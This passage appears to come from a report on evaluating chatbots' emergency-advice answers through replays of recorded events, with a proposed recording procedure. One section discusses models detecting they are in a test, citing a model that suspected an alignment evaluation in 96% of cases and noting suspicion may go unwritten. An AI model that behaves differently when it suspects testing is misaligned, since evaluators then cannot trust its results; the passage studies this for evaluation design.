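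A replay of alerts and news also leaves out social media posts. In the June 2025 war, Grok declared a fake video of collapsing buildings real after reading accurate reports of Iranian strikes from CNN, CBS News and Newsweek. A replay would need both the video and those reports to reproduce the mistake. Many of Full Fact's cases also depend on pictures or videos, which a text timeline can't include. In the first hour of many disasters, doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. AI tools make more mistakes under those conditions, according to research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, cited by NPR.

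People follow up on poor answers, which a replay with fixed questions leaves out. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually improves its answer. An anxious user might instead push the chatbot towards the answer they want, for example by writing, "But my neighbour has already gone home." Testers can add one or two scripted replies like these at each decision point. But the scripts cover only the replies their writers expect, and the live tests described here mostly leave out follow-up questions too.

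A replay also can't show how the answers change the event. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 households leaving a town follow a chatbot's advice to take the northern road. If that road carries 1,000 cars an hour and is already full, the extra 500 cars add half an hour to the queue. In a replay, the same advice would look harmless. A small live test doesn't measure this effect either, because nobody acts on answers that only the testers read.

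### Whether a model takes the replay for real

An opening line such as "Today is February 10, 2026" is true in a live test but false in a replay, where the model's output may express doubt about the date, as Qwen's did at first in the war study.

A model that infers it is probably in a replay might also infer that the testers were unlikely to choose a fire that went out within hours, and so predict disaster with a higher probability. This is another reason to include emergencies that caused little harm.

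Suspicion could also make a model's advice more cautious than usual. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Old fire bulletins may arouse less suspicion than a scenario designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. Testers can search the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down. Comparing the model's replay answers with those it gave during the real event would provide better evidence.

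### Recording an emergency for later replays

Such a comparison is possible only if someone recorded the event as it happened. BTF-2, whose developers first asked its questions live, shows that the idea works for ordinary forecasting. Gemini 3.0 Pro made some of the original forecasts from summaries of live web research. Liptay and colleagues later gave the same summaries to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Brier score improved from 0.138 to 0.129. Fresher news can't explain the improvement, since the summaries hadn't changed.

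For an emergency, the procedure could look like this:

1. Before the season starts, write the questions, the schedule and the scoring criteria.
2. During the emergency, put the questions to public chatbots. Save each answer with its time, its sources and copies of the pages it cites.
3. Save the official alerts, the main local news sites and a sample of widely shared posts, including false ones.
4. Afterwards, have graders score each live answer using only the record up to that moment.
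5. Replay the saved record to the same models and compare the results with their live answers.
6. Replay it to new models as they come out.

Step 4 guards against hindsight bias, and step 5 shows how far to trust the replay. If a chatbot gives safe advice in 70% of its live answers, but the model behind it does so in 90% of its replay answers, the difference probably comes from the app's search, filters or hidden instructions. The agency would then know that its replays make this chatbot look safer than it is.

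The recording need not be expensive. Asking six chatbots five questions every half hour would produce 1,440 answers a day. The most expensive of the four main agents in BTF-2 cost $0.55 per forecast, and at that price a day's answers would cost about $800. Software can send the questions through an API, but people should also type some of them into the public apps by hand. Six rounds a day by hand would produce 180 answers, as many as NewsGuard collected from chatbots for NPR.

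A recording eventually stops being a fair test, because later models learn about the event in training. Claude Opus 4.7 has a training cutoff in January 2026, and when Liptay and colleagues ran it on their October questions, it appeared to use knowledge from after October. A new model may also search for pages that the earlier chatbots never opened, so testers should save far more than the pages cited in the live answers and record which of the new model's searches find nothing in the archive.
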